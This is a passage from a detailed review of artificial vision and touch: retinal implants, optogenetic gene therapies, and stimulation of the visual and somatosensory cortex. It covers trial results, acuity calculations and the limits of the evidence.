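The size of the pixels sets a limit on how much detail the chip can convey. A person with 20/20 vision can resolve details one arcminute across, which is a sixtieth of a degree. Kochnev Goldstein and colleagues take one degree of the visual field to cover 288 micrometres of retina. A 100-micrometre pixel therefore covers

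100 ÷ 288 ≈ 0.347 degrees ≈ 20.8 arcminutes.

The finest detail the chip can convey is thus about 20.8 times as large as the finest detail visible with 20/20 vision. This corresponds to an acuity of about 20/417, which researchers often round to 20/420.

Holz and colleagues measured the acuity of PRIMA users by projecting test symbols directly onto the chip, without the camera or any magnification. Each symbol was a ring with a gap, and participants had to say where the gap was. Their average acuity was 20/417, exactly the predicted value. Individual results varied, and eye movements can improve resolution somewhat beyond the pixel limit by sampling the image repeatedly. Still, the close match suggests that the pixels limit these users' vision more than their surviving neurons do.

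The same calculation gives an acuity of about 20/2,190 for the Argus II's 525-micrometre electrode spacing. The best user did better, perhaps by moving the camera across the target.

PRIMA users can read smaller print by magnifying the camera image up to 12 times, but they then see less of the scene. The chip is 2 millimetres wide and covers about 7 degrees of the visual field. At five times magnification, it shows only about 1.4 degrees of the scene, less than the width of a thumb at arm's length.

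Smaller pixels would avoid this trade-off. Pixels 20 micrometres wide would allow an acuity of about 20/80, and a chip with pixels that size reached the limit of natural vision in rats. In human patients, however, a layer of debris, often around 40 micrometres thick, separates the chip from the bipolar cells, and the electric field from a small, flat pixel fades too quickly to cross it well. Jensen and colleagues' simulations suggest that raising the electrodes on tiny pillars would solve the problem, but no one has yet tested that design in people.

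### The PRIMA trial

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published Holz and colleagues' trial in October 2025. Surgeons at 17 hospitals in five European countries implanted the chip in 38 people with geographic atrophy in both eyes. The participants were 79 years old on average and had an acuity of 20/320 or worse in the treated eye. The researchers tested 32 of them after a year. Of the other six, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable.

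Eye doctors often express acuity in logMAR, the base-10 logarithm of the smallest detail a person can resolve, measured in arcminutes. A score of 0 is 20/20, a score of 1 is 20/200, and each letter on a standard chart is worth 0.02. An improvement of at least 0.2, or ten letters, counted as meaningful in the trial, and 26 of the 32 participants achieved it. The average gain was 25.5 letters when participants could choose whether to use the glasses, so they could read letters about a third as large as before. The largest gain was 59 letters. Without the glasses, average acuity was the same as before surgery.

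Much of the gain probably came from magnification. Participants could adjust the zoom during the letter test, and the chip's resolution was about the same as that of their surviving peripheral retina. Holz and colleagues put the typical gain from other magnifying aids, such as implantable telescopes, at 0.24 logMAR, about half the average gain with PRIMA. But the trial had no control group, so it doesn't allow a comparison between PRIMA and such aids in similar patients. The implant itself restored vision in a blind area, where 30 of the 32 participants could see something. One of them, Sheila Irvine, had previously seen "two black discs", according to NIHR Moorfields Biomedical Research Centre's *Pioneering PRIMA eye device restores reading vision to blind eyes* (2025).

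Of the 32 participants, 27 said they used the device outside the clinic to read letters, numbers or words. A co-author of the trial told the BrightFocus Foundation, a charity that funds research on eye disease, that reading remained slow. Twenty-two participants reported medium or high satisfaction, but a questionnaire about the effect of poor vision on daily life showed no clear change. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference on that measure. Science Corporation designed the trial and analysed the data.

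Half of the 38 people who received the implant had at least one serious adverse event. The most common of the 26 events were raised pressure in the eye (six cases) and tears at the edge of the retina (five). Three people developed a hole in the centre of the retina, and one had a detached retina that needed further surgery. Twenty-one of the events occurred within two months of the operation, and all but one of those cleared up within another two months. The area of dead tissue grew by 8.5 square millimetres over the year in treated eyes, compared with 2.5 in the other eyes. Holz and colleagues attribute the difference to the surgery.

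On 22 July 2026, Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces European Commercial Launch of PRIMA* reported that PRIMA had received a CE mark, which allows the company to sell it in 30 European countries. The company expected the first commercial operation to be in Germany. PRIMA is not yet approved in the United States.

### Giving surviving cells a light-sensitive protein

In optogenetic therapy, a doctor injects a modified virus into the gel that fills the eye. The virus carries the gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein, into retinal cells, which then make the protein and place it in their membranes. Because the therapy does not repair the faulty gene that caused the blindness, a single treatment could in principle work for many forms of retinitis pigmentosa.

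Most optogenetic systems use channelrhodopsins, which are ion channels from green algae, or modified versions of them, according to the review *Visual Neurorestoration*. Light opens these channels, letting positive ions into the cell, and a ganglion cell fires when enough of its channels open. In natural photoreceptors, light starts a chain of chemical reactions that greatly amplifies the effect of each photon. Channelrhodopsins lack this amplification, so they generally need much brighter light.

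*Partial recovery of visual function in a blind patient after optogenetic therapy* (Sahel, Boulanger-Scemama and colleagues, 2021) describes the first person to regain some vision through optogenetic therapy. He had retinitis pigmentosa and, before treatment, could not detect any objects by sight. The team gave his ganglion cells the gene for ChrimsonR, a channelrhodopsin that responds to amber light, which is safer for the retina than blue light. He wore goggles that detected local changes in brightness and projected matching pulses of amber light into the treated eye.

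He began training with the goggles almost five months after the injection and first noticed an improvement seven months after that. Sorbonne University's *Optogenetic Methods Restore Partial Vision in a Blind Patient* (2021) reports his test results. He located and touched a large notebook in 36 of 39 attempts (92%), but a smaller staple box only 36% of the time. He counted glass tumblers correctly 63% of the time. In another test, the researchers repeatedly placed a tumbler on the table and removed it while recording electrical activity from his scalp. A computer program used the recordings to determine, with 78% accuracy, whether the tumbler was there. The relevant activity was concentrated over the visual cortex.

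The patient's performance improved only when he wore the goggles after treatment, which is strong evidence that light acting on ChrimsonR was responsible. But the tests measured whether he could find objects, which is only weak evidence of how they looked to him. He was also only one patient in a small safety trial. The review *Advantages of human opsins in optogenetic visual restoration* describes the doses in that trial as very low and probably insufficient for effective treatment.

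### A controlled trial of MCO-010

The American company Nanoscope Therapeutics has developed an optogenetic therapy called MCO-010 that does not require goggles. It gives bipolar cells an opsin that responds to ordinary indoor and outdoor light. In a trial called RESTORE, the company randomly assigned 27 people with advanced retinitis pigmentosa to three groups of nine. One group received a low dose in one eye, another received a high dose in one eye, and the third received a sham injection.

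ICER reports that after a year, average acuity had improved by 0.38 logMAR in the low-dose group and 0.34 in the high-dose group, compared with 0.05 in the sham group. Both differences from the sham group were statistically significant. Average acuity at the start was 2.2 logMAR, about the level at which a person can see a hand moving. An improvement of 0.38 would bring that to 1.82, roughly good enough to count fingers.

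Results varied widely between patients. After a year, seven of the 18 treated people had improved by at least 0.3. The number rose to ten at week 76 but fell to five at week 100. The test may have missed some smaller improvements, because 15 of the 18 began at the worst score it could record.

In two other tests, participants walked around obstacles to a lighted panel or identified shapes, under progressively dimmer light. The treated group improved more on both tests, but neither difference was statistically significant. Three of the nine people in the sham group improved by six light levels on the walking test, the largest improvement possible. Practice or expectation might explain this, and the researchers did not check whether participants had guessed which treatment they had received.

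The treatment caused no serious adverse events, although inflammation and raised eye pressure were common. The virus also appeared to have reached cells in the untreated eye, probably by travelling along the optic nerves, so it may have entered brain cells too. ICER rated the treatment "promising but inconclusive", but its advisory panel voted 10 to 2 that the evidence was adequate to show a net benefit over usual care.

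Nanoscope Therapeutics (2026) has since reported that treated patients still had an average improvement of about three lines on the eye chart after 152 weeks. That follow-up had no sham group, although untreated vision would normally have declined in that time. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted for review the company's application to sell MCO-010 as Mogenry, according to *FDA accepts BLA for MCO-010 in retinitis pigmentosa* (Filkins, 2026). The treatment remains unapproved in late 2026, and Retinal Physician, a trade publication, gives the first half of 2027 as the target for a decision.

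### Where the artificial part ends

The four approaches hand over to the patient's own tissue at different points:

| Approach | Last artificial stage | First native stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argus II | Metal disc on the front of the retina | Ganglion cell, often excited through its axon |
| PRIMA | Pixel behind the retina | Bipolar cell |
| ChrimsonR with goggles | ChrimsonR in a ganglion cell's membrane | The rest of that ganglion cell |
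| MCO-010 | Opsin in a bipolar cell's membrane | The rest of that bipolar cell |

The artificial part of the two implants is a device outside the neuron, while in optogenetic therapy it is a foreign protein, ChrimsonR, that detects light within an otherwise native cell. ChrimsonR only opens a path for ions, so the cell still needs its own pumps and channels to produce a spike, as it does when an electrode stimulates it.

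The foreign protein also takes on the job of detecting light, which belonged to a different kind of cell. Bipolar cells and almost all ganglion cells do not normally detect light, so the treatment gives them a new ability without removing any of their parts. The patient's own cells build the protein from a gene, so it isn't a non-living part like a silicon chip.

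## What do people see when the visual cortex is stimulated?

Implants in the visual cortex can work without the optic nerve, which retinal treatments need. They reliably produce phosphenes, but phosphenes from many electrodes often don't combine into a picture. Engineers had long assumed they would, as they had with the Argus II.

### From camera to cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, lies at the back of the brain. Like a retinal ganglion cell, each V1 neuron responds to light in one small part of the visual field, called its receptive field. Neighbouring neurons have neighbouring receptive fields, so V1 contains a map of the visual field. Each hemisphere covers the opposite half of the field. Stimulating one point on this map produces a phosphene at the matching point in the visual field.

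As with retinal implants, the image usually comes from a camera on a pair of glasses. A processor reduces it to a few features, such as the edges of objects, and selects the electrodes whose phosphenes lie along those edges. This requires a map of where each electrode's phosphene appears to the individual user. Researchers make the map by activating each electrode in turn and asking the user to point to where the light appeared.

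The map in V1 devotes far more cortex to the centre of the visual field than to the edges. Cortical magnification, M, is the number of millimetres of cortex that serve one degree of the field. van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues (2024), in *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation*, calculate it as

M = k(b − a) / [(r + a)(r + b)],

where r is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees. Their constants come from a fit to human data: k is 17.3 millimetres, a is 0.75 degrees and b is 120 degrees. Two degrees from the centre, this gives

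M = 17.3 × 119.25 / (2.75 × 122) ≈ 6.1 millimetres per degree.

Ten degrees from the centre, the figure is only about 1.5.

### The size of one phosphene

The size of a phosphene should depend on magnification and on how far the current spreads. In van der Grinten and colleagues' model, a current I activates tissue within a radius of

R = √(I / K),

where K is 675 microamperes per square millimetre. A neuron twice as far from the electrode therefore needs four times the current.

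Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (2021), tested a blind woman who needed 66.8 microamperes on average to see a phosphene. For that current,

R = √(66.8 / 675) ≈ 0.31 millimetres.

The activated patch is therefore about 0.63 millimetres across. At 6.1 millimetres of cortex per degree of vision, it should produce a phosphene about 0.10 degrees wide, or roughly 1 millimetre at arm's length. The woman did compare her phosphenes to pinpoints at that distance. The same current should produce a phosphene about 0.43 degrees wide at ten degrees from the centre of gaze.

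The model is only a rough guide. It implies that quadrupling the current doubles a phosphene's width, but stronger currents made the woman's phosphenes brighter without making them measurably larger. In the mice that Wu and colleagues studied, some cells 800 micrometres from the electrode responded to about 80 microamperes, although the formula predicts that they would need 432. Phosphenes probably also have a minimum size. As *Adapting Brain-Like Neural Networks for Modeling Cortical Visual Prostheses* (2022) explains, even a phosphene from a single neuron should be about as large as that neuron's receptive field, because the neuron's spikes do not indicate where in the field the light fell.

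### The first implants

In 1968, Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin reported placing an electrode array on the right visual cortex of a blind woman. She saw light in the left half of her visual field, according to *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface*. Brindley developed three wireless arrays in all. According to *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness*, he set platinum electrodes in a backing shaped to fit a plaster model of a typical brain, and each array produced many phosphenes.

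William Dobelle's team placed a Teflon array on the inner surface of the visual cortex, with a connector that passed through the skin. Since the phosphenes did not form letters, the team used six of them as the dots of braille characters. One blind volunteer could read this "visual braille" with 73% to 85% accuracy, according to *Playing the electric light orchestra*. A later system with 64 electrodes and a television camera let a blind person walk between objects in a room. But Dobelle's implants led to infections, seizures and equipment failures.

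Electrodes on the brain's surface need currents of around a milliampere or more, which activate several millimetres of cortex. In 1996, Schmidt and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health reported that fine electrodes inserted into a blind volunteer's cortex needed only tens of microamperes, and that two electrodes half a millimetre apart could produce separate phosphenes. Many of the electrodes broke early in the experiment, so the team could do very little testing with patterns.

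### Tracing letters on the brain

A letter is hard to recognize when several probes press it into the palm at once, but easy when someone traces it with a fingertip. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision* (2020), Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues applied the idea of tracing to the visual cortex of two blind people and of sighted people who had temporary electrodes on the brain before epilepsy surgery.

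Stimulating several electrodes at once never produced a recognizable letter. In one sighted participant, stimulating five electrodes together produced two large phosphenes instead of the expected five. The researchers therefore stimulated the electrodes one after another, in the order a person would draw the letter. To fill the gaps, they could also divide the current between two neighbouring electrodes, which produced a phosphene between the positions where the two electrodes' phosphenes usually appeared. By changing the proportions, they moved one blind participant's phosphene in steps from about 13 degrees right of centre to about 5. When they changed the proportions continuously, the participant said it looked "like a line being drawn".

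Both blind participants drew shapes that matched the intended ones without being told what to expect. One named 14 of 15 patterns correctly from a set of five, and the other named 37 of 40 from a set of four. The team's highest reported speed, 86 forms a minute, came from an easier test in which the participant only had to say whether a line went up or down and was right 26 times out of 30.

The drawings are better evidence of shape perception than speed or accuracy, because Dobelle's volunteer had read visual braille at 30 characters a minute without seeing letter shapes. But the drawings do not always show that a person saw a whole shape at once. One participant's implant needed about two seconds per electrode, so a letter took about ten seconds and appeared as a series of separate phosphenes. The participant could still work out the shape, perhaps by remembering where each phosphene had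 been.

Tracing also limits how much an implant can show because it presents one moving point at a time. An object may move before the implant finishes drawing it.

### A blind volunteer with 96 electrodes

Fernández and colleagues studied a 57-year-old volunteer who had been unable to perceive light for 16 years. Surgeons in Spain implanted a square array of 96 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, near the border between V1 and the next visual area, V2. They removed it after six months, as planned.

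The participant saw phosphenes even without stimulation, as many blind people do, and in the first days after the operation they appeared every five to ten seconds. She needed two months of almost daily sessions to learn to tell them reliably from the ones the implant produced. The researchers then gave her 1,000 real stimulations mixed with 500 sham ones, playing the same tone each time. She reported a phosphene for 947 of the real stimulations and only 23 of the sham ones, so her reports depended on the current, not the tone.

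Of the 96 electrodes, 88 produced phosphenes, usually white. Stimulating several together sometimes produced lines, and the participant spontaneously recognized some patterns as letters. One pattern looked like an L, although the researchers had not expected it to. In tests with two possible answers, she could distinguish pairs such as L and C at least 70% of the time. She learned to tell a "big O" from a "small o" without error. But the team could not produce every letter of the alphabet, and she did not recognize many of the patterns as letters.

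Near the end of the study, the team connected the array to a camera on a pair of glasses. She moved her head to scan a computer screen and correctly identified which of four positions contained a white square in all 150 trials. Her average time fell from 8.6 to 5.4 seconds after two days of training. She could have located the square by noticing a change in brightness as the camera passed over it, without seeing a square.

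The array could also record the activity of nearby neurons. In one test, the researchers stimulated one electrode ten times with the same current. The surrounding neurons fired more, but she saw a phosphene only the last four times. She reported seeing something in about 75% of all trials in which stimulation increased local firing. So extra firing near the electrode was not enough for a phosphene, but this doesn't settle whether activity in V1 is part of what realizes the experience.

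### Letters in monkeys with 1,024 electrodes

A single array covers only a small part of V1. The array in the Spanish study was 3.6 millimetres square, or about 0.13 square centimetres, while human V1 covers 25 to 30 square centimetres in each hemisphere. In 2020, Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a much larger implant in two sighted macaques (*Shape perception via a high-channel-count neuroprosthesis in monkey visual cortex*). Each monkey had 896 electrodes in V1 and 128 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway.

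Before the operation, the monkeys learned to answer questions about dots on a screen by moving their eyes. Afterwards, the researchers replaced the dots with electrical stimulation. The monkeys had to judge whether two phosphenes lay side by side or one above the other, which way a sequence of phosphenes moved, and which of two letters a group of 8 to 15 simultaneous phosphenes formed. Guessing would have been correct half the time on each task.

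| Task | Monkey L, phosphenes | Monkey L, dots on screen | Monkey A, phosphenes | Monkey A, dots on screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment of two dots | 70% | 83% | 64% | 79% |
| Direction of movement | 76% | 74% | 69% | 89% |
| Choice of two letters | 81% | 88% | 71% | 93% |

The monkeys could not describe what they saw, and they might have learned only which eye movement earned a reward after each strange sensation. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the first trials with each new set of electrodes. In the letter task, one monkey was above chance by the third trial and the other by the seventh. In a control test, the researchers assigned arbitrary eye movements to patterns that did not form letters, and the monkeys were still guessing after 100 trials. This is good evidence that the stimulation looked enough like the letters the monkeys had learned for them to recognize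 it. It is weaker evidence that they saw clearly, because they had only two letters to choose from and did little better than chance with some sets of electrodes.

The recordings from V4 may help explain why Fernández and colleagues' volunteer sometimes saw nothing. When researchers stimulated the monkey's V1 at different strengths, the response in V4 closely tracked whether the monkey detected a phosphene. For one electrode, V4 activity reached half its maximum at 12.4 microamperes, and the monkey detected half the phosphenes at 12.6. Stimulation may therefore need to affect areas beyond V1 before it produces a phosphene.

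Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) followed the same two monkeys for more than three years in *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys*. Over the study, fewer electrodes produced phosphenes, and the monkeys became worse at detecting real spots of light in the parts of the visual field processed by the implanted cortex. After the monkeys died, the team found that this area of cortex had degenerated.

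### Why phosphenes do not add up to a picture

The number of electrodes is only part of the problem. Neighbouring electrodes in the Spanish volunteer's array were 0.4 millimetres apart, which corresponds to about 3.9 arcminutes of the visual field two degrees from the centre of gaze. If each electrode worked as an independent pixel, this spacing would allow an acuity of about 20/80, far better than the 20/417 that PRIMA users achieved. Yet the volunteer could recognize only a few letters, which researchers had chosen by trial and error, while PRIMA users could read letters on a chart.

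One reason is that phosphenes merge. When the team stimulated two of her electrodes together, she saw a single, larger phosphene 76% of the time. Each electrode activates a patch of tissue about 0.63 millimetres wide, so the patches should overlap for the closest pairs. But overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because timing also mattered. When the researchers waited more than 250 milliseconds between stimulating two neighbouring electrodes, she saw two phosphenes at least 90% of the time.

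A T made of phosphenes also does not produce the same activity in V1 as a visible T. A visible T mainly excites neurons that prefer vertical or horizontal lines, whereas an electrode excites the neurons around it whatever their preferences. Beauchamp and colleagues suggest that tracing a shape may work better because it engages the brain's motion-processing circuits, which can contribute to the perception of form.

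The phosphenes are also less uniform than pixels. They differ in size, brightness, colour and shape between electrodes and between people, as *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025) notes. Their positions follow the map in V1 only approximately. Fernández and colleagues' volunteer saw all her phosphenes in the region that brain scans had predicted. Within that region, their arrangement did not clearly match that of the electrodes, so a row of electrodes may not produce a row of lights.

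Phosphenes can also fade when stimulation is repeated. In Schmidt and colleagues' volunteer, a phosphene grew dimmer when the researchers repeated the stimulation every four seconds. To reproduce this in their simulation, van der Grinten and colleagues had to include an effect of past stimulation that takes about 33 minutes to fall to 37% of its initial strength. Fernández and colleagues found no significant fading over 30 repetitions, so the effect may depend on the person or on the stimulation. If phosphenes fade, a stationary object could gradually disappear from view while the camera is still pointing at it.

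Eye movements cause a different problem. The map in V1 is relative to the direction of gaze, so a phosphene appears to move when the eyes do. If a user looks to the left without turning their head, a camera on their glasses still films the same scene, but the phosphenes appear further to the left. Users can avoid this by keeping their eyes still and scanning with their head, or the device can track their eyes and adjust the image to match.

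These problems make it hard to say how many electrodes useful vision would require. Studies in which sighted people look at simulated phosphenes suggest that a few hundred electrodes might be enough for recognizing letters, while fluent reading might take thousands. Chen and colleagues warned in 2023 that such estimates may be too low, because several of the studies assumed precise control over each phosphene's brightness, which nobody has yet achieved.

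### Implants in late 2026

The largest current human implant comes from a team led by the Illinois Institute of Technology. On 29 October 2026, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced that its surgeons had implanted the device in a third blind person (Laws, 2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*). The system uses small wireless stimulators, so unlike Dobelle's, it needs no connector through the skin. The third recipient has 34 stimulators with 16 electrodes each, or 544 electrodes in total. The first two operations took place in 2022 and 2024. In the third, the surgeons aimed for exact locations on the cortex instead of choosing them at their own discretion, as they had before.

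The team compares vision with the implant to looking at the world through the holes of a colander. Users cannot recognize faces, read or watch television with it, and they still need a cane or guide dog. The trial will test whether it helps them with simpler visual tasks. The implants are permanent, which gives users more time to learn to use them but also makes the tissue damage in Chen and colleagues' monkeys more worrying. The Illinois team has reported no lasting medical side effects in its three participants so far.

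A case from another trial shows why researchers also have to keep testing users' natural vision. *The unexpected sight*, published in February 2026, describes a man who had been completely blind for more than three years because of damage to both optic nerves. After researchers began stimulating his visual cortex, he regained enough natural sight to perceive light and motion and read large words. One case cannot establish that the stimulation caused the recovery, but without testing his natural vision separately, the researchers might have attributed what he saw through his eyes to the implant.

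Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, is developing a cortical implant called Blindsight that also uses a camera and a wireless link. In June 2025, Musk said the first human implants would come within six to twelve months, but in October 2026 the company had still not announced one (AI Shift News, *Neuralink Blindsight*). In November, Musk called the device ready "from an engineering standpoint" and said it was awaiting regulatory approval (Edwards, 2026, *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight*). The FDA gave it a "breakthrough device" designation in 2024, which speeds up review but is not approval. On 3 December 2026, Musk said the first human implantation was coming soon (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*), so there are no reports yet of what a person sees with Blindsight.

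## What do people feel when the touch cortex is stimulated?

The somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body, much as V1 contains a map of the visual field. Stimulating one point in the hand area of this map usually makes a person feel something on the matching part of the opposite hand, even if a spinal cord injury stops signals from that hand reaching the brain. Researchers use these sensations to add touch to robotic hands that paralysed people control with their brain activity.

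### One grasp with a robotic hand

A bidirectional brain–computer interface carries signals both ways. It records activity in the motor cortex to control a robotic or virtual hand, and it stimulates the somatosensory cortex when that hand touches something. Researchers first combined the two functions in monkeys in 2011, according to the review *Neuroprosthetics*. A paralysed person could use such a system to pick up a cup as follows:

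1. The person tries to reach for the cup, and electrodes in the motor cortex record spikes from nearby neurons.
2. A computer program called a decoder, trained on earlier recordings from the same person, turns the spikes into commands for the robotic arm and fingers.
3. The robotic index finger touches the cup, and a sensor measures the force.
4. The system selects an electrode that makes the person feel something on their own index finger, and uses the force to set the strength of the pulses.
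5. The person feels the contact and starts to lift. If the robotic finger presses harder, the sensation becomes stronger.
6. When the hand lets go, the force falls to zero and the pulses stop.

Shelchkova, Downey and colleagues (2023) found in *Microstimulation of human somatosensory cortex evokes task-dependent, spatially patterned responses* that stimulating the touch area also changes activity in the motor cortex. The decoder that reads movement signals may then misclassify this activity as an intended movement.

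Even so, artificial touch can make a robotic arm much easier to use. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher et al., 2021) reports that one person with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs), using a bidirectional interface, controlled the arm substantially better when they could feel contact as well as see it. The median time spent grasping and moving an object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site. The sensation was useful, but the faster times are little evidence of how it felt, because a plain buzz at the moment of contact might have helped nearly as much.

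### Where people feel the touch

An electrode's projected field is the part of the body where a person feels its stimulation. Greenspon, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *Evoking stable and precise tactile sensations via multi-electrode intracortical microstimulation*, mapped these fields in three people with spinal cord injuries. A typical field had a small area of strong sensation with blurred borders. Because single electrodes usually produced only weak sensations, participants had trouble quickly telling where on the hand they felt them. Stimulating several electrodes with overlapping fields produced a stronger sensation that was easier to locate.

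In area 3b of the somatosensory cortex, the map of the fingertips lies deep inside a fold, beyond the reach of the 1.5-millimetre electrodes approved for use in people. Surgeons therefore usually aim for area 1, which is nearer the surface. *Intracortical Somatosensory Stimulation to Elicit Fingertip Sensations* (2021) describes how careful mapping during the operation allowed one team to produce sensations in eight fingers of a single participant.

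The locations of the sensations also last. In July 2026, *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans*, by Greenspon, Hobbs and colleagues, reported on five people who had had their implants for 2 to 10 years. The sensations stayed on the hand throughout, which bears on how far an injured brain reorganizes itself. UPMC says that a sensation continued after the stimulation stopped in about one in 23,000 trials, and that most of these sensations lasted less than ten seconds and none hurt.

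The electrodes did deteriorate. On average, 64% still reliably produced sensations at the end of the study, and the current needed to produce a sensation rose by about 3.5 microamperes a year. At that rate, an electrode that needed 20 microamperes at first would need 55 after a decade, which is still less than the 80 microamperes Hughes and colleagues used in some tests. In the person with the oldest implant, 60% of the electrodes worked after ten years.

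### What the touch is like

In 2016, Flesher and colleagues published one of the first studies of this kind in a person. Hughes and colleagues, who later worked with the same man, report that some electrodes made him feel touch and pressure on his paralysed hand, while others produced less natural sensations such as vibration and tingling. People in other studies have reported warmth, squeezing, goosebumps and "pins and needles". When researchers ask how natural a sensation is, people typically answer "possibly natural".

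Stimulation can also produce a feeling that a limb is moving or has changed position. *Proprioceptive and cutaneous sensations in humans elicited by intracortical microstimulation* (Armenta Salas, Bashford and colleagues, 2018) reported such feelings in the arm of a paralysed participant, along with sensations on the skin. Some electrodes produced both kinds, and feelings of movement or position were associated with stronger currents.

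Stronger pulses and longer trains of pulses both made the touch more intense on every electrode that Hughes and colleagues tested in the man from the 2016 study. Faster pulses often made it weaker, though the researchers had expected them to make it more intense too. They delivered one-second trains at 60 microamperes and varied the rate from 20 to 300 pulses per second. On more than half the electrodes, the sensation was strongest at 100 pulses per second or fewer and weakened as the rate increased. Some electrodes in a second man also produced their strongest sensations at the lowest rate.

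Animal experiments had suggested that faster pulses would always feel stronger, but they were a poor guide to how stimulation feels at higher currents, because many of them measured how much current an animal needed to detect the stimulation. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that faster pulses were easier to detect when the current was very weak. Their first participant had to say which of two intervals contained a barely detectable train of pulses. He was right 80% of the time at 300 pulses per second but only 42% at 20, which was no better than guessing.

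The pulse rate also affected the kind of sensation, in ways that depended on the electrode:

| Electrodes whose sensation was strongest at | Typical sensations |
| --- | --- |
| Low rates | Pressure, tapping, touch and "sparkle" at 20 pulses per second |
| Middle rates | The same at 20 pulses per second, with buzzing, vibration and sharpness at 100 |
| High rates | Usually nothing at 20 pulses per second, occasional touch or pricking at 100 |

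When the researchers ignored intensity and sorted the electrodes only by the man's descriptions, they got almost the same three groups. Electrodes in the same group also tended to be close together in the cortex. Both patterns would be unlikely if he had chosen words at random, so the descriptions probably reflect differences between the neurons that each electrode activates.

### Edges and movement on the skin

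One electrode can signal where a robotic finger touches something and how hard, but not what shape the object is. In *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human cortex*, Valle, Alamari and colleagues stimulated two participants through several electrodes at once. The researchers chose three electrodes whose projected fields formed a line on one finger. Without knowing the purpose of the experiment, the participants spontaneously described a shape with a particular orientation.

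Participants felt movement when the electrodes were activated one after another, each for half a second, with a 10-millisecond gap between them. One description was "something moving on my fingertip". If the pulses on two electrodes overlapped in time, participants felt a single event in two places. If the gap was longer than half a second, they usually felt separate taps. Similar limits apply when real objects touch the skin in sequence.

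The first participant generally did better, and only he took some of the tests:

| Task | First participant | Second participant | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line along the finger, line across it, or no line | 85% | 65% | 33% |
| Direction of movement | 76% | 78% | 25% |
| Flat, convex or concave surface | 64% | Not tested | 33% |
| Pen, can or ball held in several fingers | 79% | Not tested | 33% |
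| Five letters, all electrodes at once | 37% | Not tested | 20% |
| Five letters, electrodes in sequence | 48% | Not tested | 20% |

As in the vision experiments, spontaneous descriptions and drawings are better evidence of how the stimulation felt than the scores are. The length and angle of the lines participants drew matched the predictions from the individual projected fields fairly well.

Tracing a letter helped, as it had in Beauchamp and colleagues' work on vision, but simultaneous stimulation worked better for touch than it had for vision, possibly because the projected fields blended helpfully. When two fields on a fingertip were only a few millimetres apart, participants felt one continuous touch. This blending can turn three spots on a finger into an edge, although in more complicated shapes it sometimes left only a vague area of sensation.

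Participants could also tell which of two movements was faster if the speeds differed by about 56%, a threshold that Valle and colleagues consider similar to that of natural touch. Their judgements changed when the researchers altered the distance between the projected fields but kept the timing the same, so the participants were not relying only on how long the pulses lasted.

### The feel of a cat or an apple

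In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2025), three men with tetraplegia designed their own sensations. Each man touched a tablet showing a picture of a cat, an apple, a towel, a piece of toast or a key. He used his left hand, which he could still partly move, and felt the stimulation on his right hand.

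The men could adjust the current, the pulse rate, the emphasis on the beginning and end of contact, and the overlap between one electrode and the next. The researchers reassigned the controls at random in every trial, so the men had to search by feel for the setting that best suited the picture.

One man said a sensation was "just like petting a cat" and mentioned its warmth. Another said, "I found the perfect apple", and called it smooth, curved and a little cool and wet. The researchers then replayed the sensations without the pictures and asked which object each one represented. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Two of the men scored 36% and 37%, but the man who described the apple scored only 22%, even though he was usually very sure of his answers.

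He had spent an average of 2.4 minutes designing each sensation, while the others spent six or seven, so he may not have found settings that felt very different from one another. His descriptions of the sensations also changed significantly when he could see a picture, so at least for him, much of the impression of touching an apple probably came from the picture.

The other two men did better than their overall scores suggest. Many of their wrong answers were objects with a similar feel. When the researchers counted only whether an answer was correctly hard or soft, the men scored 66% and 81%. For warm or cool objects, they scored 65% and 76%. Random choices among the five objects would have been right about 52% of the time on either measure:

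(3/5)² + (2/5)² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

So stimulation alone seems to have conveyed something about hardness and temperature to these two men, though not enough for them to identify most objects. The effect was not stable either. When the researchers replayed some of the sensations 3 to 17 weeks after the main experiment, all three men scored at about chance level.

Verbaarschot and colleagues point out that people who stroke a real cat can usually see it too, and that seeing it contributes to the experience. That is a good reason to test artificial touch together with vision, as people would use it in daily life. But a vivid description that someone gives while looking at a picture cannot show how much of the experience the electrical pulses produced.

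### How imposed firing differs from natural touch

When a finger touches an object, some neurons in the somatosensory cortex respond most strongly to edges with a certain orientation, while others respond most strongly to curved surfaces, rough textures or movement in one direction, according to *Biological and bionic hands*. This selectivity is stronger in area 1, where most of these implants sit, than in area 3b.

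As in the visual cortex, an electrode cannot stimulate these neurons selectively. An edge sliding left across a fingertip mainly excites neurons that respond most strongly to leftward movement, whereas an electrode near those neurons also excites neighbours that respond most strongly to rightward movement.

The timing of the stimulation is also unnatural. Natural contact produces a large burst of activity when the finger touches the object and another when it lets go, with relatively little in between. A standard train of stimulation pulses stays at the same strength for as long as contact lasts, and each pulse makes many cells fire at almost the same time.

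People still feel recognizable touches, and Valle and colleagues' participants felt edges even though no single electrode selectively activated the neurons that prefer edges. A person can therefore feel an edge even if the stimulated patch of cortex doesn't first receive the detailed pattern of input that a real edge would cause. Selective neurons may still matter, because activity spreads from the electrodes through living synapses, and a line of active electrodes may excite neurons that prefer lines more than others.

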